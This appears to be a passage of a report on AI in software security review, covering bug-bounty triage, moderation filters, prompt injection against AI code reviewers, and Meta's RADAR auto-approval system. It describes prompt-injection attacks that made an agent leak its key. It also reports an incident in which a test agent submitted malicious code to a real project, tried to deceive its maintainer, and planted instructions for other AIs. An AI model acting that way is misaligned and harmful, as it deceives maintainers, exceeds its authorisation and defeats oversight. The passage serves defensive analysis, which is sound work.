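Recall can't be calculated for the GitHub run because nobody examined the more than 118,000 repositories that MalTotal passed. The laboratory tests do measure recall, but like Airbnb's test, they include only cases that somebody had already found. The same limit applies to the result that Doutre and colleagues report for BewAIre, which detected 95.5% of the confirmed malicious packages in Datadog's collection.

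Some attacks go undiscovered for years. In October 2026, Arghire (2026) reported in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* on a campaign that had been publishing malicious npm packages since August 2023. Public advisories missed some of its eight packages, according to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026), so a test built from those advisories would have missed them too. A test can also include an undiscovered attack among its harmless samples, in which case it would count a correct detection as a false alarm.

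Known samples also go out of date. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports Amazon's warning that generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like. Datadog's simulated attacks and its security testers' attempts to deceive the detector help, but both cover only what the people running them think of.

Attacks that come to light after a detector is running provide a fairer test, because nobody could have tuned the detector to them. In May 2026, BewAIre flagged a malicious update to the npm package node-ipc within five minutes, and Datadog warned its customers less than 50 minutes later. One success is not enough to estimate a detection rate. To do that, a team can keep every verdict and check the detector's original verdict on the code whenever anyone discovers a new attack, although this record will still omit attacks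 that everyone missed.

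## Filtering abusive submissions and harmful requests

Software projects publish an address where strangers can report vulnerabilities, and some pay a bounty for each real one. Language models have made these reports much easier to write, whether or not the vulnerability is real. A filter for junk reports resembles the filters that moderate users' posts and those that stop people from using an AI model to break into computers. An error in any of the three can harm someone outside the team that runs it.

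### The flood of reports at curl

curl is a free program and library for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, closed its bounty programme on January 31, 2026. As Stenberg explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, the programme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000 since 2019. But in 2025 the share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from above 15% to below 5%. Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours. Even at half an hour each, the team spent at least 30 working hours on reports for every real vulnerability. The most expensive reports were long, well written and wrong.

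The problem changed within months. In April, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% of them were real vulnerabilities. By October, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026), the junk was "practically gone" and all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent. A filter that rejected machine-written text would have blocked the junk in 2025 but would have rejected every real vulnerability in 2026.

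Ending the rewards was probably not the main reason for the improvement. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. AI tools were also improving quickly in those months.

Better reports also made more work, because the team could no longer dismiss most of them. In May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that more than one report was arriving a day and that he worried about his colleagues' health. During one stretch in October, about ten arrived each day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The project now limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

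A filter would now have to separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs reported as vulnerabilities, as a scan by Anthropic shows. curl joined the company's free scanning service for open-source projects and in November received 45 reported vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says the curl team judged that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Only 11% of the reports therefore described vulnerabilities, but 91% described real problems. Part of the difference arose because the team had recently raised its bar for the lowest severity level. Agarwal found a similar tendency to exaggerate. Agents told to challenge other agents' findings lowered the severity score in eight of nine cases.

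The reports are mostly accurate and the dispute is over how much they matter, so a spam filter can't fix this. The curl project can't ignore the minor ones either, because if it refuses to list a real flaw, someone else can get it listed through the CVE catalogue's appeals process. Since October 26 curl has instead asked people to post reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of past submissions fell below high severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that attackers will get slightly longer to exploit these flaws. More than 50 public reports arrived in the first few weeks, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*.

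### Why other bounty programmes paused

The Internet Bug Bounty is a shared fund that rewards people who find flaws in widely used open-source software. HackerOne, the company that runs it, stopped taking new submissions on March 27, 2026. Agarwal attributes the pause to AI-assisted submissions overwhelming triage (the sorting of reports by validity and urgency). HackerOne (2026) instead says in its notice that AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. The fund's rules support HackerOne's account, because they allowed a claim only after the project's maintainers had confirmed the flaw, fixed it and published an advisory. Junk reports would have failed before reaching the fund.

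The pause also stopped rewards at Node.js. The project's *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that Node.js is run by volunteers and has no budget of its own for bounties. It still accepts vulnerability reports through HackerOne.

Google suspended its bounty for open-source software on October 1, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, adds that Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain and expects to announce its plans in the first quarter of 2027. The programme paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. These payments may be why Google still received invalid reports after curl had nearly stopped receiving them, though Google published no counts to compare.

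### Judging the report or the person who sent it

Bounty platforms have responded with two kinds of filter. One judges the report, and the other limits who may submit and how often.

Limiting who can submit reports is simpler, because nobody has to decide whether a reported flaw is real. In July, GitHub (2026) began requiring researchers to have a minimum score on HackerOne, based on their earlier reports. Newcomers get up to four submissions to establish a record. GitHub also cut its public rewards and created an invitation-only tier, where a critical flaw earns at least $30,000 instead of $10,000.

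A reputation score does little to deter someone who can open a new account next week, as Stenberg complained in 2025. Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, therefore checks identities. Its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks that spring, and it traced part of the increase to security firms that seemed to be sending weak reports from many accounts and using the verdicts to train their own AI systems. From May, researchers had to verify their identity before submitting to its managed bounties, but not to its unpaid reporting programmes. Bugcrowd now also bans accounts that submit in bulk, and people who want to return must appeal and prove who they are. Ten invalid reports in a row trigger a review and possibly a 30-day suspension, and accounts with poor records can have only a few reports waiting at once.

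These rules put most of the burden on honest newcomers, who have no record yet and may not want to hand over identity documents. GitHub's four submissions and Bugcrowd's unpaid programmes remove only part of that burden.

HackerOne also uses AI agents to filter the reports themselves, closing those the agents consider clear spam, duplicates, out of scope or merely informative. In November, *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reported that agents were processing close to half of all submissions, after a quarter in which volume was 130% higher than a year earlier. If a researcher comments on a report that an agent closed, a person reviews it. HackerOne says the agents match or beat its human analysts on these simpler verdicts, but it doesn't publish either error rate. The most important error is closing a report of a real vulnerability. If agents closed 10,000 reports and were wrong about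 1% of them, 100 valid reports would depend on the researchers who submitted them noticing and objecting.

### How a model applies a written policy

A traditional moderation classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples of permitted and forbidden content. If the rules change, the developer has to label new examples and retrain it. Newer models instead read a policy along with each item they judge. The developer writes the policy, including definitions, exceptions and borderline cases, and the model returns a label, often with an explanation.

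Meta's Llama Guard models label content "safe" or "unsafe", but a developer can also use the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" as a score and block anything above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more abuse but blocks more innocent people, the same trade-off as in code review.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that reason through a developer's policy before answering. In the hardest published test, a model received several policies at once and had to apply all of them correctly for its answer to count. Even the larger model succeeded less than half the time. OpenAI warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks, and that reasoning about every item is slow and expensive. It therefore suggested using a small, fast classifier to choose which items gpt-oss-safeguard examines.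 As with Datadog's two-stage detector, any abuse that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

The policy has to include knowledge that the model lacks. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu argues that a general-purpose model cannot reliably triage bug reports until someone teaches it the product's architecture, its known false positives and the evidence a report must include. At Splunk, the software company the article describes, people still make the final decision.

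Two moderation models can disagree about the same item. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people. The systems differed considerably in what they labelled hate speech, and they disagreed more about groups defined by education, class or personal interests than about similar statements on race, gender and sexual orientation. Using artificial sentences let the researchers change only the group named in a sentence, but it does not show how often such disagreements occur with real posts. A company that replaces its moderation model may change who gets blocked even if its written policy stays the same.

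Filters can make more errors on submissions from people who write in a second language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven AI-text detectors. On average, they wrongly flagged about 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but rarely flagged essays by American schoolchildren. Those detectors are now old, but a project that filters bug reports by style could have the same problem, because many researchers write in a second language and some use AI only to improve their English. An average error rate would hide this difference, so a team should measure false alarms separately for each language it receives.

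### Misuse filters at AI providers

Companies that run AI models also filter the requests people send them. A classifier reads the request, the answer or both, and the provider can then refuse, stop the answer partway, or send the request to a less capable model.

Anthropic has published error rates for one such filter. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, mainly concerning chemical weapons. In an automated test, the classifiers reduced the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on a sample of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance. At that rate, there would be 3,800 extra refusals per million requests.

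These results probably overstate how well a filter can handle security requests, because defenders routinely ask for the same things as attackers, whereas few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a chemical weapon. Stenberg notes that reports to curl now often include a good reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, which a model can produce in "a prompt or two". A reproducer proves that the flaw is real, but it may also be the first step in an attack. A filter that blocked all requests for reproducers would prevent researchers from checking their findings, and project maintainers would receive more unverified reports.

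The refusal rate across all traffic is also a poor measure of how a filter affects defenders. Suppose 1% of requests concern security and the filter wrongly refuses a fifth of them. Those refusals are only 0.2% of all requests, but security staff have one in five of their requests refused. To measure this harm, a provider has to test the filter separately on legitimate security work.

Sending a request to a weaker model is less disruptive than refusing it, but it can be harder to notice. OpenAI did this with some security requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. An engineer who doesn't know about the switch may take the weaker model's failure to find a flaw as a sign that the code is safe. The log for an AI reviewer in a pipeline should therefore record which model answered each request.

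Providers try to avoid blocking defenders by verifying users' identities. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets verified people and organisations use its models for security work with fewer restrictions, and Agarwal lists it as the route to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a cybersecurity model. SecurityWeek reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had limited access to GPT-5.4-Cyber and Claude Mythos to prevent abuse. Verification makes misuse easier to trace, but it does not establish a user's intent, and a criminal can steal a verified account. It also favours employees of known companies over volunteers, who do much of the security work in open-source software.

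### Automated risk review before a launch

Some companies also use AI to judge their own products before release. NPR reported in May 2025, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks. Until then, staff had assessed most new features before launch. Under the plan, a product team would complete a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision listing the risks and the conditions for launch. The team itself would then confirm that it had met those conditions.

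Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex issues. The documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas such as risks to young people. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automated checks replaced some manual reviews.

The system depends on the product team's answers to the questionnaire, much as an AI reviewer can depend on the author's description of a change. A team that has not thought of a risk will leave it out. As in code review, misses draw fewer complaints than false alarms, and people harmed by a wrongly cleared feature may not know it was reviewed. To find such mistakes, the company has to give a random sample of cleared features a full human review.

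### A remedy for people the filter blocks

When a filter blocks someone's report or account, that person needs to be told about the block and the reason for it, and needs a way to reach somebody who can reverse it. They can't override the decision themselves and may not even know about it, whereas a developer who gets a mistaken comment from an AI reviewer can check the code and ignore the comment.

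Bounty platforms offer some ways to contest a decision. On HackerOne, a comment is enough to get a person's attention, while Bugcrowd requires a formal appeal from accounts it has banned. GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* (2026) directs researchers who dispute a decision to HackerOne's mediation service, because GitLab's own support staff can't overrule it. Explaining decisions in detail can be risky, since the firms that Bugcrowd suspected of training AI on its verdicts would have learned even more from detailed reasons. A platform can limit this by naming the rule that a report broke without revealing how the filter detected it.

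The European Union's Digital Services Act requires many online services to offer users remedies. When a service that stores users' content removes an item or suspends an account, Article 17 generally requires it to explain why and to disclose any use of automation in the decision. Under Article 20, online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, must let people complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints, and the platform may not leave them to automated systems alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions are not binding. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules unless they run a very large platform.

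Article 23 of the Act also requires platforms to act against anyone who often sends plainly unfounded complaints. They must stop processing that person's complaints for a reasonable period, but only after a warning. Bugcrowd's suspensions follow a similar idea.

These rules concern content that a service stores for its users. They do not cover an AI reviewer that comments on a company's own code, or probably most refusals by an AI model. If a provider blocks a security researcher's request, the researcher therefore usually has only the remedy that the provider chooses to offer.

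Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language, which can reveal that a filter works well in English but badly in, say, Maltese. But the Act does not prescribe one way to calculate an error rate, and complaints alone give a poor estimate. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 items, 500 of them wrongly. If 300 people complain and 90 win, the platform could report that it reversed 0.9% of its blocks, or 30% of those that people contested. The true share of wrong blocks is 5%. To estimate that share, the platform needs people to check a random sample of all blocked items, including those nobody complained about. To estimate how much abuse the filter missed, they must also check a separate sample of the items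 it let through.

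## Protecting the reviewer from manipulation by the people it judges

The author of a pull request writes most of what an AI reviewer reads about it, including the code, its comments, the title and the description. An abuse filter that screens bug reports is in the same position, because the sender writes the whole report. Human reviewers also depend on what authors tell them, but a language model may follow instructions in text that it should only judge, which makes prompt injection possible.

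### Why there is no complete fix

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, which web developers can prevent by sending a visitor's input separately from the database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model receives its instructions and the material to judge as one stream of text, and it predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to prioritize their instructions, or mark where outside material begins and ends. Both measures make an attack harder, but neither creates a firm boundary. Filters that block known phrases are less useful, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully prevented, and warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" it.

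Developers should assume that some attacks will succeed, and should limit what those attacks can achieve. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a given system, a language model may be the wrong tool.

### Wrong approvals and misused access

An attacker doesn't need prompt injection to get a harmful change approved, because ordinary context can change a model's verdict and a dishonest author can choose that context. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) found that some reviewers approved a vulnerable change under one description and rejected it under another, and that the strongest models were the most consistent.

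An attacker may instead want to use the reviewer's own access. A reviewer that runs inside a pipeline may have access to passwords, access keys and private code, and to tools that run commands or post messages. David C says the worst case is the damage an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The attack can work even if the reviewer rejects the change, so a reviewer that only gives advice is just as exposed. It can also finish before anyone reads the review, as in the campaign against Datadog, where the pipeline ran the attacker's command within seconds.

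OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, warns in its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* that outsiders can run up a large bill by repeatedly triggering a paid reviewer. Customers of Anthropic's managed review service can set a monthly spending cap, but once they reach it, the service skips reviews until the next month or until an administrator raises the cap. A gate therefore has to treat a skipped review as unfinished.

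### What vendors warn about

Anthropic warns that its *Claude Code Security Review*, a tool that teams run in their own pipelines, is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and is suitable only for trusted pull requests. It recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer's approval before outsiders' changes can start the pipeline. A project can use the tool to look for honest mistakes in colleagues' code but shouldn't rely on it to screen changes from strangers.

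Anthropic also offers Claude Code Action, a more general agent that can review code, answer questions and make changes. More than 12,000 public workflows use it, according to Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*. By default, only people with write access to the repository can start it. OpenAI's Codex Action has the same default, and teams can relax this restriction in both.

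Anthropic's *Security* page for Claude Code Action describes the setting that lets other people start the action as risky and advises using it only for jobs with very few permissions, such as labelling bug reports. When a team turns the setting on, the action tries to remove secrets from the environment where the agent runs commands. Anthropic says this reduces the risk from prompt injection but does not eliminate it. Teams can also let other automated accounts start the action, but it does not check their permissions. If a team allows all such accounts on a public repository, one created by a stranger may be able to start the action.

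The write-access check controls who can start a review, but a stranger's text still reaches the model when a maintainer requests a review of that stranger's pull request. Claude Code Action first removes several kinds of hidden text, and a team can limit whose comments it reads. Anthropic warns that people may find new ways around this filtering and advises maintainers to inspect the raw text themselves. The security checklist in OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* also includes sanitizing pull request text and checking it for hidden content before the model reads it.

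### Flaws disclosed in 2026

Microsoft began investigating Claude Code Action after seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used AI tools from several vendors. The action could run commands in an isolated environment that held no secrets, but its file-reading tool worked outside that environment. In a laboratory test, Microsoft's researchers used injected text to make the agent reveal its access key for Anthropic's models. Neither the model's training to refuse such requests nor GitHub's scanner for leaked credentials prevented this. Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, and on May 5 Anthropic blocked the tool from reading the sensitive files.

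Another disclosure concerned a mistake in the check on who may start the action. The mistake let the action treat outsiders' content as trusted, according to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk*. In the worst case, an attacker could have put malicious code into the action's own repository, and that code could have reached the projects that use the action. The article advises users to upgrade to the latest version and review their permissions and secrets.

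GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run AI agents in pipelines, had a similar problem. Vaughan (2026), in *GitLost and the Agentic Workflow Injection Threat*, reports that on July 6 the security company Noma disclosed a way for an outsider without credentials to make them leak data from private repositories. Microsoft recommends their design as a way to isolate untrusted text, so even a system built with isolation in mind can have gaps.

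Anthropic's May fix closed one route to the secrets, but it did not give the model a way to separate instructions from data. Teams also get such fixes only if they update. OWASP advises teams to pin every third-party action to an exact version and to wait a few days before adopting a new version, so others have time to notice a malicious release. Anthropic's setup example for its security reviewer instead uses the newest version. Teams that copy the example get fixes at once, but they would get malicious code just as quickly if an attacker got into the repository. Teams that follow OWASP's advice need a way to adopt urgent security fixes sooner.

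### Limiting what the reviewer can reach

Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, under which an AI workflow should never have more than two of these: untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. The table applies the rule to four possible reviewers.

| Reviewer | Reads untrusted text | Can reach secrets | Can post or change things | Meets the rule |
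|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on strangers' changes, with no secrets in reach | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checks strangers' changes against internal systems, but cannot post or change anything | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reads only text that trusted staff wrote, with full access | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comments on strangers' changes in a pipeline that holds release keys | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

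David C cites a simple version of the same idea, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. OWASP advises removing all of a workflow's permissions by default and granting only those each job needs. A reviewer that leaves comments needs to read the code and write to the pull request, but not to edit the code or publish a release. OWASP also recommends restricting the pipeline's outgoing network traffic, which makes it harder to send stolen data elsewhere.

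Keeping every secret away from a reviewer is difficult, because a team that runs one in its own pipeline needs a key to pay for the model. Microsoft's researchers obtained such a key. OpenAI's action protects its key by removing the agent's administrator rights by default. Microsoft advises using a separate key for each workflow and watching for unusual use, so that the team can cancel a stolen key without interrupting other work. Logs also need protection. Anyone can read the logs of a public repository, so Claude Code Action hides its full output by default, but GitHub's debugging mode turns full output on automatically.

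A managed service such as Anthropic's Code Review avoids some of these problems because it runs on Anthropic's servers, away from the secrets in the customer's pipeline. But to use it, the customer installs an app that has more access than reviews require, because its permissions also cover other Claude features. *Security* lists permission to change code and manage workflows, the latter for features that Anthropic has not yet released.

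Minimal permissions do little to prevent a wrong approval. A reviewer whose job includes approving changes needs permission to approve them, and a manipulated reviewer can misuse that permission without accessing any secrets.

### Checking claims against the code

Melo and colleagues advise treating everything the pull request's author writes as claims to test. The reviewer first lists these claims, then checks each one against the changed lines, the surrounding code, the tests and the project's history. This resembles the separate checking step that helped one model resist false scanner notes in Liu and Gao's experiment.

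Some claims depend on evidence outside the repository, which the reviewer may be unable to consult. The safest policy is to give such a claim no weight until a person has confirmed it, although this will delay some honest changes. The check is also only as reliable as the model performing it, and that model still reads the author's text. Melo and colleagues tested one attempt at a time, so their results do not cover an attacker who reads the reviewer's objections and tries again.

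The reviewer needs the author's description of what the code is for in order to notice when the code does something else. Withholding the description would remove one source of influence, but the author could still influence the reviewer through comments in the code.

Microsoft suggests telling the model to treat all submitted material as untrusted and to refuse anything outside its one task. It sees this as a way to block simple attacks and make the agent more predictable, to be backed up by other protections.

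Whoever submits a change for review must not be able to edit the reviewer's instructions. Anthropic's Code Review gives the highest priority to a file of review instructions in the repository, so a change to that file can alter every later review. Claude Code Action loads a project's settings from the existing code base, so the change under review can't replace them. A simpler component that Anthropic offers for building custom tools lacks this protection and doesn't check who started the run. A team that builds its own reviewer has to add both protections, and should also require a person to approve any change to the instructions.

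### Rule-based checks in parallel

A scanner with fixed rules does not follow instructions in a description or a comment. OWASP recommends running such scanners on every relevant pull request and blocking the merge when they find a serious problem. It specifically recommends scanning the files that define the pipeline, where a mistake can give an outsider's code access to secrets.

These scanners find only the patterns in their rules, so they can't replace the AI reviewer. GitHub's credential scanner missed the key in Microsoft's test because the key no longer matched the scanner's pattern.

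The scanner's result should go directly to the merge gate. If a language model decides which alarms to discard before they reach the gate, as in the filters Tencent tested, an author who can influence the model may be able to suppress a correct alarm. A team can still use a model to explain or rank alarms, as long as the model cannot clear an alarm that blocks a merge.

### Human approval for outsiders

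GitHub can require a maintainer's approval before an outsider's pull request starts any automated work. OWASP recommends applying this to all outside contributors. The weaker setting covers only first-time contributors, so an attacker can avoid it by first making one harmless contribution. Each approval should cover only one exact version of the code, so any later edit needs a new approval.

Requiring a maintainer's approval for outsiders' changes protects the pipeline's secrets only if the maintainer looks carefully at each change before letting it run. That takes away some of the benefit of an AI reviewer, since a person has to read strangers' submissions first. The approval requirement also doesn't protect against a stolen insider account, or against someone who has spent months earning a project's trust.

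The outsider may also be an AI agent. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on hacking exercises in simulated networks, with internet access and without the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and tried to deceive its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. An agent also tried to leave instructions where other AI systems might follow them, so an AI reviewer could encounter prompt injection that no person wrote.

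These conditions differ from those of public products, and errors in the setup made some of the exercises harder than AISI intended. AISI does not know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, but its later investigation suggests that the conditions don't fully explain it. In October, AISI (2026) reported that the incident was partly due to failures of alignment, which means acting as intended and respecting limits. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recreation of the test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers showed similar results. A maintainer therefore can't rely on a submitting agent's assurance that its change is harmless.

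AISI credits human review and ordinary security practice with preventing the worst outcomes. It adds that several cases were close calls that depended on people's vigilance, and that no technical barrier was in place that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

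## Deciding which changes the AI may approve alone

Human reviewers can stop an attack that fools the AI reviewer, but Meta no longer has enough of them to read every change. The number of changes each developer submits rose by 51% in a year, and Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the rise to AI agents. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. Meta built RADAR to approve some changes without human review and leave the rest to people.

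### How RADAR selects changes

RADAR first sorts each change by who or what wrote it. Some programs apply the same fixed edit across the code base. Engineers approve such a program once, and its changes then merge without individual AI review. Changes written by a language model vary, so RADAR examines each one.

Many of these changes come from RACER, Meta's tool for giving routine jobs to an AI agent. It works from runbooks, each a prepared prompt for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents (failures in live software) in the past 60 days and engineers rejected or reversed few of them. Meta caps how many changes each runbook can merge in a day and permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or touch sensitive areas.

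| Author of the change | AI reviews each change | Usual risk limit | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed rules | No | None | Engineers approve the program |
| Program that uses a language model | Yes | Safest 20% | Engineers approve its configuration |
| RACER runbook | Yes | Safest 20%, or 50% for trusted runbooks | Clean 60-day record, daily cap |
| Person | Yes | Safest 5% | Suitable role, on-call team |

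RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting) and code that already requires extra reviews. For changes written by people, it also excludes certain file types and phrases.

The risk limits in the table refer to the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause problems, mainly production incidents. A limit of 5% admits only the 5% of changes with the lowest scores. Changes made by people face a stricter limit than those made by trusted runbooks, perhaps because a runbook repeats one kind of job and a person's changes vary more. Each part of the company can set its own limits. One has effectively dropped the score for automated changes and relies on the AI review.

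The AI reviewer then reads the code and classifies every edit. Safe categories include removing unused code, reformatting, and adding tests or log messages. Risk signals include a likely bug, a security flaw, a performance problem, and a change that would take a lot of effort to review. The AI reviewer can approve the change only if every edit is in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any risk signal sends the change to a person. The paper does not report how often reviews with a confidence of 8 are correct.

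RADAR also runs automated checks with fixed rules before it merges anything. An approved automated change then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. A human author whose change passes can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, no human review is required, although the author can still ask for one. If one kind of change causes an incident, Meta can pause automatic approval for that kind without shutting down the whole system.

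### What Meta's results measure

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

RADAR admits only changes that were unlikely to cause trouble, so these ratios do not show that it finds flaws better than people do. In an example from the paper, a risk score flags 10% of changes, and those include 60% of the ones that cause incidents. The flagged changes then cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, a gap due to selection alone. RADAR's usual limits are stricter than this, and it adds other exclusions, so even an AI reviewer that approved everything it received might have had a very low incident rate.

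The ratios also cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge. Adams and colleagues do not give separate figures for the changes it merged and those it did not. A footnote is unclearly worded but seems to mean that experts examined every incident and concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them.

The results are even weaker evidence about security, because a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years and never count as an incident, whereas people usually notice quickly when a change breaks a live service. A low risk score may not help much either, since a model that predicts incidents could give one to the small changes that often introduced permission flaws at Airbnb.

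Meta also relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and RADAR's approval rate afterwards was 60.3%. Adams and colleagues report no loss of safety, but they give one set of ratios for the whole period instead of comparing before and after. They acknowledge that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

RADAR's record therefore supports only the conclusion that a company can merge hundreds of thousands of carefully selected changes this way without a visible rise in incidents. To learn how many flaws the AI reviewer catches, Meta would have to test it on changes with known flaws, or randomly assign qualifying changes to RADAR or to people and compare the results.

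### The case for ending mandatory human review

Meta requires human review unless a change qualifies for automatic approval. Monperrus would instead have agents approve most changes and people review only the exceptions.

Monperrus starts from the premise that agents can meet every goal of code review at lower cost than people. He lists the goals as finding defects, enforcing a consistent style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. The premise is most convincing for style, which automated tools already handled well. As evidence of agents' general ability, he cites SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix reported problems in open-source projects. The best success rate rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But those agents are given a description of the problem, whereas a reviewer has to find it without one. In CRBugBench, which tests that harder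 task, the best agent missed 28% of the open-source bugs.

Monperrus argues that an agent can spread knowledge by explaining a change more fully than a busy colleague would. He accepts that teams may lose informal conversations and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace them. He makes no separate argument about team awareness.

Monperrus's next premise is that having AI write code and people review it cannot last. One reason is that agents produce changes faster than people can read them, which Meta's backlog supports. The other is that AI-written code looks plausible even when it is wrong, so reviewers approve it without real scrutiny. For this Monperrus cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, which is evidence that human review was already weak. But it predates coding agents, so it is not evidence of how people review AI-written code. If people do approve such code too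 readily, they may do the same with the high-risk changes that Monperrus would leave to them, although they would have more time for each one.

Finally, Monperrus argues that human review of routine changes already takes more time than it is worth. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and the author of a change often waits more than a day for a response. As agents improve, fewer flaws remain for people to catch. He does not estimate the benefits of human review, but it has some, since Claude Opus 5 missed about a fifth of the CRBugBench bugs that human reviewers had caught. Whether catching such bugs justifies the time depends on the code, because a team might accept a few more confusing menus but not a few more ways to bypass a login.

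### Objections and replies

One objection Monperrus answers is that a model may silently approve a flaw where a person would admit to being unsure. He proposes requiring several independent agents to agree before a change merges, and training reviewers to abstain when uncertain. But agents can make the same mistakes, so their agreement may add little. Abstaining also helps only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.

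Another objection is that if similar models write and review the code, the reviewer may overlook the kinds of flaw that the coding model tends to introduce. Monperrus recommends specialised security models for the final check because recent ones outperform traditional scanners on benchmarks, but a high score does not show that the reviewer's mistakes differ from the coding model's. A team can check whether they differ by testing the reviewer on flaws that the team's own coding agents have introduced.

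The objection about accountability is that law and company policy assume a named person made the decision, so nobody may be responsible when an automated approval causes harm. Monperrus replies that ethical scrutiny belongs in the planning of software and in monitoring after release. He would govern agent review like any other automated check and send uncertain or high-risk changes to people. This reply leaves open who is responsible for a harmful change that the agent classified as routine. For changes written by people, Meta partly addresses the problem by requiring the author to belong to a team that is on call when something fails. A company that lets agents both write and approve changes needs to name an owner for those changes too.

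Monperrus also concedes that prompt injection has no complete defence, which is a strong reason not to let an agent approve changes from strangers. His argument is best supported for the routine changes that RADAR already accepts, and is much weaker for code that attackers might target.

### Whether the AI may also repair what it finds

An AI reviewer can often propose a fix for a flaw it reports. If it is also allowed to merge the fix, the same system finds the problem, writes the solution and judges the result.

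The evidence on AI-written fixes is disputed. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), from the password manager company 1Password, reports a test of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software including Linux and Chrome. The researchers chose flaws whose complete fixes required changes to several files, functions or paths through the code. The models made 6,480 attempts, and the researchers excluded 400 in which the model appeared to have looked up the official fix.

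| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without other harmful changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but altered unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

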